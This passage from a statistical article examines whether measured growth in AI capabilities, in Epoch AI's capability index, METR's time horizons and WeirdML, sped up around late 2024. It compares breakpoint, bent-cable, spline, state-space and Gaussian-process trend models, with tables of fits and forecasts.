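A quadratic fitted to the 13 scores has a growth rate that increases each year by 2.6 points per year. The longer series gives the same figure, but the match is partly luck. The standard error is 2.5, and the 95% interval runs from −2.9 to 8.1, so the growth rate could have been falling, steady or rising quickly.

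The result also depends heavily on OpenAI's o1-mini, the first model in the series. Its successor, o1, scored six points higher only 96 days later, and that steep first step makes the early growth look fast. Without o1-mini, the growth rate rises by 8.2 points per year each year, with a standard error of 2.8, which would be fairly strong evidence of a continuing acceleration. Nothing justifies leaving o1-mini out, but its 90% interval runs from 133 to 138, and a conclusion about whether progress is still speeding up shouldn't depend on one score that uncertain.

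METR's time horizons also hint that growth was still speeding up in 2025. *METR Time Horizons* reports a doubling time of four months for the trend over 2024 and 2025 and three months for 2025 alone. If the trend had changed only once, in April 2024, the two figures would be nearly equal, because almost all of the longer period comes after that date. However, both figures are rounded, and the 2025 trend is based on very few models.

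### Epoch's comparison of eight curves

The most thorough comparison so far is Epoch AI's, published in April 2026. It covers four measures of capability. The first is the ECI, whose series begins with GPT-3.5 in March 2022 because Epoch added an older score for that model. The second is the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon.

Epoch built the other two measures itself. One combines results on several sets of mathematics problems, from competition questions to the research-level FrontierMath. The other uses the coding benchmark WeirdML. Both use the same kind of equation as the ECI, but apply it to single questions instead of whole benchmarks to put easy and hard questions on one scale. The mathematics index has the same two anchor models as the ECI.

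Epoch fitted eight curves to each measure, listed here from the slowest implied growth to the fastest:

| Curve | Formula | Growth rate |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | y = a + bt | constant |
| Reasoning split | two unconnected lines | constant on each line |
| Piecewise line | a straight line or a hinge, whichever has the better BIC | changes at most once |
| Log-augmented line | y = a + t(b + c × ln t) | rises ever more slowly |
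| Quadratic | y = a + bt + ct² | rises steadily |
| Power law | y = a + b(t + t₀)^p | rises at a pace that depends on p |
| Exponential | y = a + b × e^(ct) | grows by a fixed percentage each year |
| Hyperbola | y = a + b/(t₀ − t) | becomes infinite at t₀ |

The time horizon is on a log scale, so an exponential fitted to it means double-exponential growth in minutes. Epoch restricted the last five formulas so that they can't represent a slowdown. If progress slowed, their closest fit would approach a straight line.

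AIC and BIC depend on how well a curve fits the scores used to estimate it. Epoch instead tested how well each curve predicted later scores, using expanding-window cross-validation. For the ECI, it first fitted every curve to the data up to June 2024 and measured how far each curve's predictions were from the scores of later models. It then added one observation at a time, repeating the fit and the measurement until the end of the series. The first cutoff was January 2024 for METR's horizons, September 2024 for mathematics and January 2025 for WeirdML.

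Epoch measured the errors over several periods but chose six months as its main test before comparing the curves, so it couldn't pick the period that favored one curve. It also repeated the test on its four versions of each series. For the two versions based on individual releases, it calculated the error both per model and per day, so that a burst of releases wouldn't dominate the result. This makes six tests for each measure.

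The reasoning split predicted best on three of the four measures, though several accelerating curves did almost as well. On the fourth, WeirdML, a single straight line predicted best. Epoch concludes that it can't determine a precise growth rate.

Epoch judged which curves were close to the best by removing one observation at a time and checking whether a different curve then came first. For the daily series, it removed a continuous tenth of the data instead. A curve joined the group of best performers if it beat the overall winner in at least 5% of these trials. With 20 or fewer observations, beating it once is enough. Epoch calls this an approximate technique, not a formal test. It shows whether a ranking depends on one or two models, but it doesn't estimate the probability that the winning curve is the true one.

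The six-month test is also poorly suited to telling a bend from a curve. The hinge fitted to the ECI scores up to December 2025 rises 7.7 points over the following six months, and the quadratic rises 8.5. That 0.8-point difference is smaller than the usual scatter of a new record around the trend, about 1.2 points. After two years the hinge has risen 31 points and the quadratic 38, a difference large enough that it could show in the scores. But only 22 months separate the first ECI cutoff from Epoch's report, so the data contain fewer than four separate half-years and no full two-year forecast.

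The reasoning split was also chosen with hindsight. Cross-validation withholds later scores from each fit, but the people who decide which curves to include can still see them. The split's success is therefore good evidence that the jump in late 2024 was real, but weaker evidence that a forecaster using the same method would have predicted it or will predict the next one.

Epoch's results therefore support an acceleration much more strongly than they support any particular shape for it. The acceleration may also be limited mainly to mathematics and programming.

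WeirdML may also contain more than a straight line. In *WeirdML Time Horizons*, the benchmark's author converts its results into task lengths and finds that they doubled about every five months, from 24 minutes for GPT-4 to 38 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. The individual models suggest a jump in the middle:

| Period | Change in horizon | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| June 2023 to June 2024 (GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | 24 minutes to 1.9 hours | 5.3 months |
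| June to September 2024 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet to o1-preview) | 1.9 to 6.2 hours | 1.8 months |
| September 2024 to February 2026 (o1-preview to Claude Opus 4.6) | 6.2 to 37.7 hours | 6.5 months |

This looks like a level shift when the first reasoning model arrived, with growth afterward no faster than before. The first doubling time is very uncertain, since GPT-4's 95% interval runs from 4 to 51 minutes. The jump is more certain because the intervals for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-preview don't overlap. If other measures contain a similar jump, both a hinge and a smooth curve will fit part of it as a change in the growth rate.

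### Errors that bend the METR series

The newest models have the most influence on whether a fitted trend curves upward, and their time horizons are the least certain. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) examines how the estimates depend on the tasks and the statistical method. METR has only about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours, and the choice of tasks alone can often double or halve a model's estimated horizon.

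An error in METR's software exaggerated the upward trend. A penalty made each model's estimated success rate fall too gradually as tasks got longer, which tended to make strong models' 50% horizons too long and weak models' too short. When METR removed the penalty in March 2026, the horizons of recent models fell by up to 20%, while those of older models changed less.

Several choices that remain open also affect the newest models most:

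| Change to the method | Effect on 50% horizons |
|---|---|
| Fit a different curve to the success rates | up to 35% lower for recent models |
| Use only the tasks that METR keeps private | 40% lower for Claude Opus 4.6; usually within 5 to 10% for others |
| Limit all task lengths to eight hours | 10 to 15% lower for recent models |
| Correct for errors in the estimated task lengths | perhaps 30% lower for the best models, though anything from 0 to 60% is possible |

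A few tasks can change a horizon estimate substantially. Without the public tasks, the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 falls from 12 hours to 7 hours and 11 minutes, almost entirely because this removes a handful of research-engineering tasks on which the model did very well. METR thinks those results are legitimate. At a doubling time of four months, this 40% reduction equals about three months of progress.

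METR notes that most of the reasonable alternatives make recent horizons shorter. This would make the series curve upward less and could remove some of the apparent acceleration in late 2025 and early 2026. METR also says the results generally stay within its published intervals, so the alternatives don't rule out a real acceleration.

Errors in task lengths are a particular problem for detecting a curve because they don't average out as more models are added. Overestimating the lengths of the hardest tasks lengthens the estimated horizon of every model good enough to solve them.

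### Four trends that fit METR's data equally well

METR calculates each model's horizon first and then fits a trend to the results. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* estimates the horizons and the trend together. It treats METR's tasks as exam questions, giving each task a difficulty and each AI model an ability. A task's expected difficulty depends on the logarithm of the time people need for it, but a task can be easier or harder than its length predicts.

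Tasks of the same length differ greatly in how difficult they are for AI. A task one standard deviation harder than average for its length is as difficult as a typical task 4.7 times as long. At two standard deviations, the factor is about 23.

Each AI model's ability is the sum of a trend in release date and the model's own deviation, because models released on the same day can differ in ability. The post tries four trends, using models up to GPT-5.2, released in December 2025. A linear trend in ability corresponds to exponential growth in the horizon, and a quadratic trend to superexponential growth. A power law can bend either way, and a saturating trend levels off like an S-curve.

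The analysis is Bayesian, so it starts with a range of plausible values for each unknown, called a prior, and uses the data to narrow that range. Each of its intervals has a 95% probability of containing the true value, if the model and the priors are right. Coding assistants chose the priors, and the post's author considered them reasonable but didn't test how much the results depend on them.

The author compared the four trends using ELPD-LOO, a score that measures how well a model predicts an observation left out of the fit. The scores differed by at most about six points, which the author treats as a tie. The average squared error of the predicted success probabilities was about 0.067 for all four.

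The forecasts were much further apart:

| Trend | Average date for one-month tasks | Average date for 125-year tasks | 95% interval for 125-year tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | September 2028 | July 2032 | June 2031 to October 2033 |
| Quadratic | November 2027 | December 2029 | July 2028 to March 2032 |
| Power law | January 2028 | June 2030 | December 2028 to January 2033 |
| Saturating | almost never | almost never | none given |

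The post uses 125-year tasks as a possible threshold for the AI Futures Project's fully automated coder. The linear and quadratic trends differ by ten months on when AI reaches one-month tasks and by more than two and a half years on when it reaches this threshold. Each interval is calculated as if its own trend were correct, so none includes the uncertainty about which trend to use.

The tie is a little less informative than it seems. ELPD-LOO usually leaves out one result at a time. If the post used it this way, an AI model's results on the other tasks would already show how capable it is, so the shape of the trend would hardly affect the prediction. Leaving out whole AI models, especially the latest ones, would be a harder test and closer to what Epoch did.

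The power-law fit gave slight evidence for acceleration, because its estimated exponent was in the superexponential range. But when the author fitted a curve that becomes infinite at a fixed date, the estimate of that date hardly moved from the prior.

*Think Fast* (2026) ran into the same difficulty with a different set of horizons, for models that answer without writing out their reasoning. An exponential fitted slightly better than a hyperbola (R² of 0.87 against 0.82). Resampling the data also changed the date at which the hyperbola became infinite so much that the researchers chose the exponential for their main estimates. This counts against using hyperbolas for forecasting, but it doesn't rule out a gentler acceleration.

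A saturating trend is equally hard to exclude. Ge and colleagues' fit places the inflection point in the past, but they note that METR's original study also fitted a single S-curve and placed its inflection point far in the future. They conclude that the data alone can't rule out either continued exponential growth or a plateau.

### Objections to the analysis

In the comments on the reanalysis, a METR researcher pointed out that the time-horizon data go back to GPT-2 in 2019, while the analysis used only METR's newer set of results. He guessed that a linear trend and a slightly superexponential power law would fit the whole period best. The author added the older models and again found little difference between the trends, which scored within about three points of each other. But the longer series had a visible kink before Claude 3.5 Sonnet that none of the smooth trends matched well.

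This changes what the original tie means. The author preferred the newer data partly because they begin at about the time of the kink. An analysis that starts there can test only whether growth has continued to speed up since then, not whether it changed suddenly in 2024. The result of that test was inconclusive, as it was for the 13 ECI scores.

The author didn't fit a hinge to the longer series because the calculations took too long. Korenblit fitted one and found only slightly more support for it than for a straight line. He also accounted for the uncertainty in how long tasks take people, which the original analysis had ignored, and found that a more pessimistic assumption about METR's estimates of those times changed little.

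Alexander Barry, a statistician who works with METR, also objected that the reanalysis treats METR's estimated task lengths like measured ones, so errors in the estimates look like real differences in difficulty. He thinks this may help explain why his own Bayesian model gives much longer horizons at an 80% success rate. The disagreement is mainly about the level of the horizons. By the post's calculation, changing the definition of 80% success moves the forecasts by about a year, which is less than the difference between a linear and a quadratic trend.

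## Trend models in which the growth rate changes smoothly

Some trend models estimate how long a change in the growth rate lasted. They cover the hinge, where the rate changes instantly, the quadratic, where it changes throughout, and everything in between. These models can't add information to two dozen uncertain scores, but an analyst can use them to find which lengths fit the scores. No one seems to have published such a fit to AI capability scores yet, although Epoch AI's data are enough to try one.

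### Two lines joined by a bend

Bent-cable regression replaces the corner of a hinge with a short piece of a parabola. Chiu, Lockhart and Routledge (2006), in *Bent-Cable Regression Theory and Applications*, write the trend as

y = a + s₀t + (s₁ − s₀) × q(t)

where s₀ is the earlier growth rate, s₁ is the later one, and q(t) has three parts:

- q = 0 before τ − γ
- q = (t − τ + γ)² / (4γ) from τ − γ to τ + γ
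- q = t − τ after τ + γ

The growth rate is s₀ before the bend, rises steadily through it and stays at s₁ afterward. The bend runs from τ − γ to τ + γ. If γ is zero, the growth rate changes abruptly at τ and the model is a hinge. The cable and the hinge are furthest apart at τ, where the gap is (s₁ − s₀) × γ/4.

Tishler and Zang invented this shape in 1981 as a computing trick, because many fitting algorithms need a derivative and a sharp corner has none. Chiu and colleagues use it to check claims of abrupt change. One of their examples is a salmon population in British Columbia that collapsed in the 1990s. With 21 years of data, the best fit was a bend from 1986 to 1998. A decline that sped up over the whole record fitted almost as well, and so did a sharp break in 1993, so a manager who fitted only a hinge would have looked for something that happened that year.

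A bent cable is also exactly the average of many hinges whose breakpoints are spread evenly over the bend. A long bend in an index could therefore come from benchmarks that each sped up abruptly at different dates.

### A logistic change in the growth rate

Bacon and Watts (1971) estimated the abruptness of a change before the bent cable was introduced. In *Estimating the Transition Between Two Intersecting Straight Lines*, they proposed a curve that has a transition parameter and includes two intersecting lines as a special case. They used Bayesian estimation to find which values of the parameter were plausible.

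A common modern version moves the growth rate along an S-shaped logistic curve:

growth rate = s₀ + (s₁ − s₀) / (1 + exp(−k(t − τ)))

The level is the integral of the growth rate:

y = a + s₀t + ((s₁ − s₀)/k) × ln(1 + exp(k(t − τ)))

A higher k means a faster transition, and the curve approaches a hinge as k goes to infinity. The growth rate takes 4.39/k years to go from 10% to 90% of its total increase. The gap between this curve and the hinge is again largest at τ, where it equals 0.69 × (s₁ − s₀)/k.

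The choice between these formulas usually matters little. *A family of smooth piecewise-linear models with probabilistic interpretations* (2020) brings seven existing models into one framework and adds three new bends, one of which can be asymmetrical. In the data it examined, the transition was gradual and symmetrical, and every symmetrical bend fit well. An asymmetrical bend might suit AI progress better if new methods spread quickly at first and then slowly, but it needs another parameter.

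### A rise from 8 to 15 points a year over 18 months

Suppose the ECI frontier grows by 8 points a year and later by 15. In one version, the growth rate changes in a day, when the frontier is at 130 points. In the other, the rate rises steadily over 18 months centered on the same day, so γ is 0.75 years.

| Months from the midpoint | Growth rate in the gradual version | Abrupt version | Gradual version | Gap |
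|---|---|---|---|---|
| −9 | 8.0 | 124.0 | 124.0 | 0 |
| −6 | 9.2 | 126.0 | 126.1 | 0.1 |
| −3 | 10.3 | 128.0 | 128.6 | 0.6 |
| 0 | 11.5 | 130.0 | 131.3 | 1.3 |
| +3 | 12.7 | 133.8 | 134.3 | 0.6 |
| +6 | 13.8 | 137.5 | 137.6 | 0.1 |
| +9 | 15.0 | 141.3 | 141.3 | 0 |

The two paths are never more than 1.3 points apart. The largest gap is almost the same for a logistic transition of the same speed, with a k of 3.66 per year. In Epoch AI's September 2026 table, the 90% intervals of recent record-holders typically extend two to three points either side of the score. Intervals are wider for the months around the supposed break. For example, the interval for GPT-4 Turbo from April 2024 runs from 123.0 to 128.8.

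The gap is also largest for only a few months, when frontier models might set one or two records. An analyst who fitted a hinge to the gradual path could reduce the gap further by tilting the two lines slightly. With these growth rates, the gap would reach 2.5 points only if the transition took almost three years.

### A bent cable fitted to the ECI

A bent cable has five parameters. An analyst can fit the curve the way Epoch fitted its hinge, but by trying many pairs of τ and γ instead of many dates. In *bent.cable*, the documentation for a fitting program, Sonderegger recommends an exhaustive search because the likelihood often has a very flat ridge instead of a clear peak.

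Chiu and colleagues also compare every pair with the best one. For least squares, the comparison is

deviance = n × ln(RSS / smallest RSS)

Pairs with a deviance below 5.99 form an approximate 95% confidence region for τ and γ together. For γ alone, the usual limit is 3.84. The table applies this to the 17 frontier scores in Epoch AI's analysis of the record to December 2025, choosing the best midpoint for each length:

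| Length of the transition | Sum of squared errors | Deviance |
|---|---|---|
| None (the hinge) | 138 | 0 |
| 6 months | 141 | 0.4 |
| 12 months | 147 | 1.1 |
| 18 months | 153 | 1.7 |
| 24 months or more | 158 | 2.2 |

The abrupt change fits best, but the scores are consistent with a transition of any length, since the approximate 95% interval for the length starts at zero and has no upper limit. Even a pure quadratic, which bends throughout the record, has a deviance of 4.5 and so lies inside the joint region for τ and γ.

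The fit is the same for any bend lasting about two years or more. Such a bend begins around October 2023 and continues past the end of the data, so the scores determine only how fast the growth rate is rising, about 5 points per year each year. A total rise of 10 points per year over two years produces the same curve as a rise of 20 over four years until the shorter one ends. The logistic version has the same problem when k is small, because halving k and doubling the total rise leaves the curvature unchanged.

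The different lengths do imply different growth rates at the end of the record. The hinge has the frontier growing by 15.5 points a year in November 2025. The open-ended bend puts it at 19 and still rising. Later scores provide a check, although Epoch has re-estimated the index since then:

| Fit to data up to November 2025 | Forecast for June 9, 2026 | Forecast for September 3, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
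| Abrupt change | 162.9 | 166.5 |
| 18-month transition | 163.5 | 167.3 |
| Transition still under way | 166.3 | 171.6 |

Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 in June, and GPT-6 Astra scored 166 in September. These results favor a transition that had mostly ended by late 2025, but they can't distinguish an abrupt change from an 18-month one. They also don't rule out a longer transition, because the standard error of the open-ended bend's curvature is about 40% of the estimate, and a slower bend could have come much closer to these scores.

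### What goes wrong with about 20 points

Chiu and colleagues tested their method on simulated data similar to the salmon series, with 21 evenly spaced points. When the true change was a smooth bend across the middle third of the data, the 95% region excluded a sharp break in only 10 of 100 trials. In 24 trials the best fit was a sharp break. When the true change was sharp, the best fit was a smooth bend in 53 trials. A best-fitting γ of zero, as in the ECI fit, is therefore weak evidence of an abrupt change.

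Epoch's series is harder to interpret than those simulations. Its growth rate rises by about 1.8 points per average interval between records, while the typical error around the hinge is 3.3 points, largely because the early scores are uncertain. That error is 1.9 times the rise, compared with 0.65 times in the simulations.

Precise measurements can distinguish a smooth bend from an abrupt one even in a small sample. An experiment on water flowing down a slope produced only 29 points, but they had so little scatter that Chiu and colleagues found overwhelming evidence of a smooth bend.

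The dates of the points matter as well as their number. The theory behind bent-cable regression requires a reasonable share of the data in each of five separate stretches: two on the earlier line, one inside the bend and two on the later line. A transition that began and ended in the long gap between GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus would contain no scores.

The usual theory also fails when the true change is abrupt, because γ can't go below zero. In that case the error shrinks no faster than the inverse cube root of the sample size, so halving it takes at least eight times as much data instead of the usual four. Chiu and colleagues warn that the 95% label may be unreliable for irregular cases like the salmon series, and the same caution applies to the ECI figures.

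A Bayesian analysis would produce a tidy interval, but with so few points the prior largely determines its upper end. As a rough illustration, the deviances above can be converted into relative likelihoods and combined with three priors, each treating every length up to some maximum as equally likely:

| Longest transition the prior allows | Median estimate | 95% upper limit | Probability of less than a year |
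|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 9 months | 22 months | 65% |
| 4 years | 15 months | 45 months | 43% |
| 10 years | 49 months | 113 months | 21% |

Each upper limit is close to the maximum that the prior allowed. A full analysis would average over all midpoints and growth rates instead of using the best fit for each length, but it would have the same problem.

Existing software also makes assumptions that don't suit model releases. The R package *bentcableAR* can allow for errors that depend on earlier errors, as those in a running maximum probably do, but this option requires evenly spaced dates, according to R Documentation's *Bent-Cable Regression for Independent and Autoregressive Data*. Epoch's daily series are evenly spaced, but treating each day as a new observation would greatly exaggerate the evidence.

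### Testing for continuous change

A fitted bend doesn't establish that the growth rate changed. Testing for a change is difficult for the same reason as in a breakpoint search, because the date and speed of the transition are undefined if no transition happened. *Testing the Constancy of Regression Parameters Against Continuous Structural Change* (Lin and Teräsvirta, 1994) presents tests that let the parameters change continuously instead of assuming a single break. In simulations of small samples, the paper found the tests' ability to detect change "very satisfactory" compared with established alternatives.

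The test replaces the unknown transition with a polynomial in time. For a linear trend, letting both the level and the slope change along a cubic path adds the terms t², t³ and t⁴. If nothing changed, the true coefficients on these terms are all zero, so the standard F test applies without a search over dates.

On Epoch's 17 scores, these three terms cut the sum of squared errors from 237 to 46. The F statistic is 16.7, far above the 5% threshold of 3.5, and the p-value is well below 0.1%. That appears to be much stronger evidence than anything from the hinge, but the fitted growth rate shows what the test has found:

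| Date | Fitted growth rate (points a year) |
|---|---|
| January 2022 | 41 |
| April 2023 | −2 |
| October 2024 | 19 |
| November 2025 | −3 |

The test rejects constant growth largely because the record begins with a steep climb and then a lull. It doesn't compare growth at the end with growth at the start. It also weights all scores equally, although the early ones are the least certain, and allows a negative growth rate, which the frontier can't really have. Keeping only the t² term tests for a steady rise or fall in the growth rate. This gives an F statistic of 4.5 and a p-value of 5.3%, just above the usual 5% threshold. The rejection is therefore evidence against a straight line, but much weaker evidence of acceleration.

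### Curves that can't stop accelerating

Quadratic, exponential and hyperbolic trends can also describe a gradual acceleration, but they have no later growth rate at which to settle. Suppose four curves all have a growth rate of 8 points a year at the start and 15 after three years. The transition is complete by then, and the other three curves continue:

| Curve | Growth rate after 6 years | Growth rate after 9 years |
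|---|---|---|
| Completed transition | 15 | 15 |
| Quadratic | 22 | 29 |
| Exponential | 28 | 53 |
| Hyperbola | 38 | 220 |

The hyperbola becomes infinite after 11 years. A smooth-transition model instead assumes that the growth rate eventually levels off, which would be wrong if AI's help with research made the acceleration self-sustaining. But the model does not fix the date in advance, so fitting it can at least show that the data contain no sign of leveling off yet.

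None of the eight curves in Epoch AI's April 2026 comparison can speed up gradually and then settle into a steady growth rate. Adding a bent cable would provide one that can, although its forecasts over Epoch's six-month test period would often be close to the hinge's.

### Reporting a length instead of a date

When an analyst reports a single breakpoint, readers are inclined to look for whatever happened that month. If the analyst instead reports an interval for the length of the transition, readers can see whether the data support an abrupt cause. For Epoch's series to December 2025, the analyst would report that growth rose from between 8 and 9 points a year to between 15 and 19, and that the change took anywhere from no time to more than two years. A complete report would also include the prior, if there is one, and whether the transition had ended by the last observation.

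Some software reports a different date, the "critical time point" at which the slope changes sign. *Therapeutic hypothermia* (2012), which fits bent cables to body temperature, notes that the formula for this point has no meaning if the slope keeps the same sign, as the slope of the AI capability frontier does.

That paper also fits repeated measurements from many individuals together, giving each its own bend and allowing some bends to be sharp. Analysts could get more information by treating separate benchmarks or companies the same way. This would show whether they accelerated together or one after another, which a single frontier series cannot show. The series would share models, training methods and scoring errors, so 20 of them would contain much less information than 20 independent ones.

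## Estimating the growth rate without choosing a curve

The hinge, the quadratic and the bent cable all fix in advance how the growth rate may change. An analyst can instead estimate the rate separately for each part of the record and see how it changes. The analyst still has to choose how many months of data to combine at each date, and with so few frontier models, that choice can change the result.

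### Gains per half-year

The simplest method is subtraction. In Epoch AI's table of September 2026, the frontier moved as follows:

| Half-year | Frontier at the end | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| July to December 2023 | 126.2 | 0 |
| January to June 2024 | 130.0 | 3.8 |
| July to December 2024 | 142.7 | 12.7 |
| January to June 2025 | 147.5 | 4.8 |
| July to December 2025 | 155.1 | 7.6 |
| January to June 2026 | 162.5 | 7.4 |

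Progress seems to have stalled, jumped in late 2024 and then continued at about 13 points a year, faster than before the jump. The whole 12.7-point gain comes from two OpenAI models, o1-mini and o1.

The table shows no new record between July and September 1, 2026. Scores for two later releases come from Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, who gives 164 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 166 for GPT-6 Astra. That would be a gain of 3.5 points since June. However, GPT-5.6 Sol also went from 161.1 to 162 between the two sets of scores, so part of the 3.5 points may come from re-estimation. The half-year's gain will probably grow, because two newer models, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, have since taken the top two places, according to Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

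The pattern depends partly on when the windows start. With windows that start in October and April, the gains from October 2023 onward are 0.3, 10.1, 8.0, 5.4 and 8.6 points, so the burst is now spread over a full year. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on March 31, 2025, the last day of the window with the 8.0-point gain. If it had come out a day later, the gains for that window and the next would have been 6.0 and 7.3 points instead of 8.0 and 5.4.

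Each gain is also the difference between two scores, so it includes the errors of both. Epoch's intervals imply a standard error of about 1.3 points for GPT-5.2 Pro, which held the record at the end of 2025, and 2.0 for Claude Fable 5. If those errors are independent, the 90% interval for the latest gain runs from 3.6 to 11.2 points. The gains in the last three half-years differ by much less than the width of that interval.

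### Local regression at several window widths

Local linear regression estimates the growth rate on a given date from all the scores near it, rather than from just two. To estimate the rate on July 1, 2025, for example, the analyst gives each model less weight the further it is from that date, fits a weighted least-squares line to the scores, and uses the slope as the estimate. Repeating this for other dates gives a growth rate that can rise or fall freely over time. The method assumes only that the rate is roughly constant near each date.

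The estimate depends on the width of the window, called the bandwidth. A narrow window follows short-lived changes but relies on few models, while a wide one averages out real changes. The table below uses the 18 overall records and a weight of 1 − (distance/bandwidth)². The sum of the weights shows roughly how many models each estimate is based on.

| Date | Growth rate, 6-month bandwidth | Sum of weights | Growth rate, 12-month bandwidth | Sum of weights |
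|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | 11.3 | 2.2 | 6.6 | 4.5 |
| July 2024 | 20.2 | 4.3 | 19.0 | 6.5 |
| January 2025 | 14.6 | 3.3 | 16.4 | 8.0 |
| July 2025 | 11.5 | 4.9 | 13.5 | 9.2 |
| January 2026 | 17.5 | 5.8 | 14.9 | 9.0 |

With the narrow window, the estimated growth rate peaks in the second half of 2024, falls and then rises again. With the wide window, it peaks in mid-2024 and falls to between 13 and 15 points a year from mid-2025. If the window were wide enough to weight all the models equally, the estimate would be 13.6 points a year at every date.

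The narrow estimate of 11.3 for January 2024 is misleading. No model set a record in the second half of 2023, so the estimate is based entirely on later models and doesn't reflect that flat period.

*SiZer for Exploration of Structures in Curves* (Chaudhuri and Marron, 1999) proposes a way to avoid relying on one bandwidth. A SiZer map has dates along one axis and bandwidths along the other. The color at each point shows whether the slope is significantly positive, significantly negative or neither. Gray marks points with too little data, which by default means an effective sample size below five. Under that default, only the estimate for January 2026 would have enough data at the six-month bandwidth.

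The standard map is of limited use here because the frontier can only rise, so most of the map would show a positive slope. Detecting acceleration requires a version that tests curvature, or a direct comparison of slopes. With the wide window, growth was 8.4 points a year faster in January 2026 than in January 2024. This difference is about 3.6 times its standard error, based on Epoch's published intervals. If the scores' errors are independent and the ECI is a fair scale, this is good evidence that growth sped up at some point between those dates.

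The apparent speed-up during 2025 is much weaker. With the narrow window, the growth rate is 6.0 points a year higher in January 2026 than in July 2025, but the standard error of this difference is 3.9 if each score has an independent error of 1.5 points. Overlapping windows make such comparisons less reliable than they look. If the December 2025 score for GPT-5.2 Pro is an overestimate, it would make growth look faster in late 2025 and slower in the months that follow.

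### Splines with a penalty on acceleration

A penalized spline fits one smooth curve f to the whole record. It minimizes

Σ(yᵢ − f(tᵢ))² + λ × ∫ f″(t)² dt

The first term measures how far the curve is from the scores, and the second adds up the squared acceleration. A very large λ penalizes acceleration so heavily that the curve becomes a straight line, while a very small λ lets it pass through every score. Software usually sets λ from the data, by cross-validation or by maximizing a form of likelihood.

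Because the penalty squares the acceleration, it favors gradual change. If the growth rate rises by c points a year at an even pace over D years, the penalty is c²/D. For a rise of 7 points a year, the penalty is about 33 if the rise takes 18 months, 588 if it takes one month, and infinite if it is instant. A penalized spline will therefore always show a gradual acceleration, even when the true change was abrupt. It can estimate the size and rough timing of the change, but it can't test whether the change was gradual.

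Simpson (2018), in *Modelling Palaeoecological Time Series Using Generalised Additive Models*, uses such splines on sediment records, which are also short and unevenly spaced. He calculates the derivative of the fitted curve and looks for periods when its interval excludes zero. An ordinary 95% interval is meant to cover the true rate at a single date, so over a whole record it will often miss the truth somewhere. A simultaneous interval covers the whole curve at once. To build one:

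- Draw several thousand curves that are consistent with the fit.
- For each, find the date at which its growth rate is furthest from the central estimate, measured in standard errors.
- Take the distance that 95% of the curves stay within, and use it in place of the usual 1.96.

If a horizontal line fits inside the band from one end to the other, the data are consistent with AI capabilities growing at a constant rate. Otherwise, the growth rate changed, and the analyst can conclude this without specifying when.

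A spline also has trouble separating a changing trend from persistent errors. Three consecutive scores above a straight line could mean that progress sped up, or that the same difficult benchmark inflated all three. In a long series, the analyst can estimate how quickly such errors fade, but 18 records are too few to estimate both that and the shape of the trend.

### A growth rate that drifts at random

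The local linear trend model treats the frontier's level and growth rate as two hidden quantities that the scores measure imperfectly. The growth rate follows a random walk. Over a gap of Δ years,

new rate = old rate + noise with variance qΔ

new level = old level + Δ × old rate + noise with variance qΔ³/3

The number q sets how quickly the growth rate can drift. If q is zero, the trend is a straight line. If q is 25, the growth rate, measured in points per year, typically changes by about 5 over one year. The dates can be irregular because Δ can be any length. With q at 25, the rate would typically drift by 4.9 over the 352 days between GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, but by only 1.0 over the shortest gap between records, 16 days.

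A Kalman filter updates its estimates of the level and growth rate one model at a time. Suppose the current estimates are a level of 155 ± 1 points and a growth rate of 14 ± 4 points per year, with unrelated errors. The filter predicts a score of 158.5 three months later, but a new model scores 160.5, with a measurement error of 1.5 points. With a q of 25, the filter raises the level about 1 point above the prediction and the growth rate from 14 to 16.2. It treats the rest of the two-point difference as measurement error.

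In this example, the uncertainty about the rate barely changes, from 4 points a year before the new score to 4.1 afterward, because the rate may have drifted in the meantime. A single surprising release is weak evidence about acceleration. A second pass, running backward from the latest model, improves the earlier estimates by using later scores.

Under the random walk, a rate that has risen for two years is as likely to fall next as to rise, so the forecast is always a straight line at the latest estimated rate. An analyst who believes that acceleration will continue can add it as a third hidden quantity, but has even less data from which to estimate it. In short series, the most likely value of q is often exactly zero, even when the true rate drifts. The estimated growth rate is then constant, and its stated uncertainty is too small.

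With matching settings, this model and the cubic version of the spline produce the same central curve, so their agreement is not additional evidence that the curve is correct.

### Gaussian processes for the rate

A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over whole curves. The analyst specifies how similar the curve's values should be at two dates, given the time between them, and the data then narrow down which curves are plausible. A common choice makes the correlation between dates s and t

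exp(−(s − t)² / (2ℓ²))

where ℓ is the length scale. With a length scale of one year, the correlation is 0.61 for dates one year apart and 0.14 for dates two years apart.

Most applications put the process on the measured quantity itself. Cahill and colleagues put it on the rate of change instead, in *Modeling Sea-Level Change Using Errors-in-Variables Integrated Gaussian Processes* (2015), and integrated it to get the level:

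y(t) = a + ∫ r(s) ds

where r is the growth rate. Researchers studying sea level wanted to know how fast it had risen at different times, and this approach estimates the rate and its uncertainty directly. Their sediment samples had uncertain ages as well as uncertain heights, which the method also handles. AI models have known release dates, so an analyst could leave that part out.

Capability analysts could also model the logarithm of the growth rate, which would keep the frontier from falling. The smoothness setting is again the main difficulty. A length scale of three months allows a sudden jump in late 2024, while one of three years fits the same scores as a slow acceleration. With 18 records, the choice between these two readings would depend largely on the prior.

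Unlike a random walk, a Gaussian process assumes that the growth rate will return to its long-run average beyond the data. If that average is 12 points a year, the current rate is 16 and the length scale is one year, the process predicts a rate of about 14.4 after one year and 12.5 after two. A forecast of slower progress could therefore come entirely from this assumption.

### A penalty that produces kinks

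Changing how the penalty measures acceleration can reverse the preference for gradual change. Kim, Koh and colleagues (2009), in *ℓ1 Trend Filtering*, choose a fitted level x for each observation by minimizing

½ Σ(yᵢ − xᵢ)² + λ × Σ|xᵢ₋₁ − 2xᵢ + xᵢ₊₁|

If the observations are evenly spaced, the expression between the bars is the change in slope at each one. The filter penalizes the absolute size of this change instead of its square. For releases one year apart, a rise of 7 points a year in the growth rate adds 7λ to the penalty, whether it happens at one observation or over ten.

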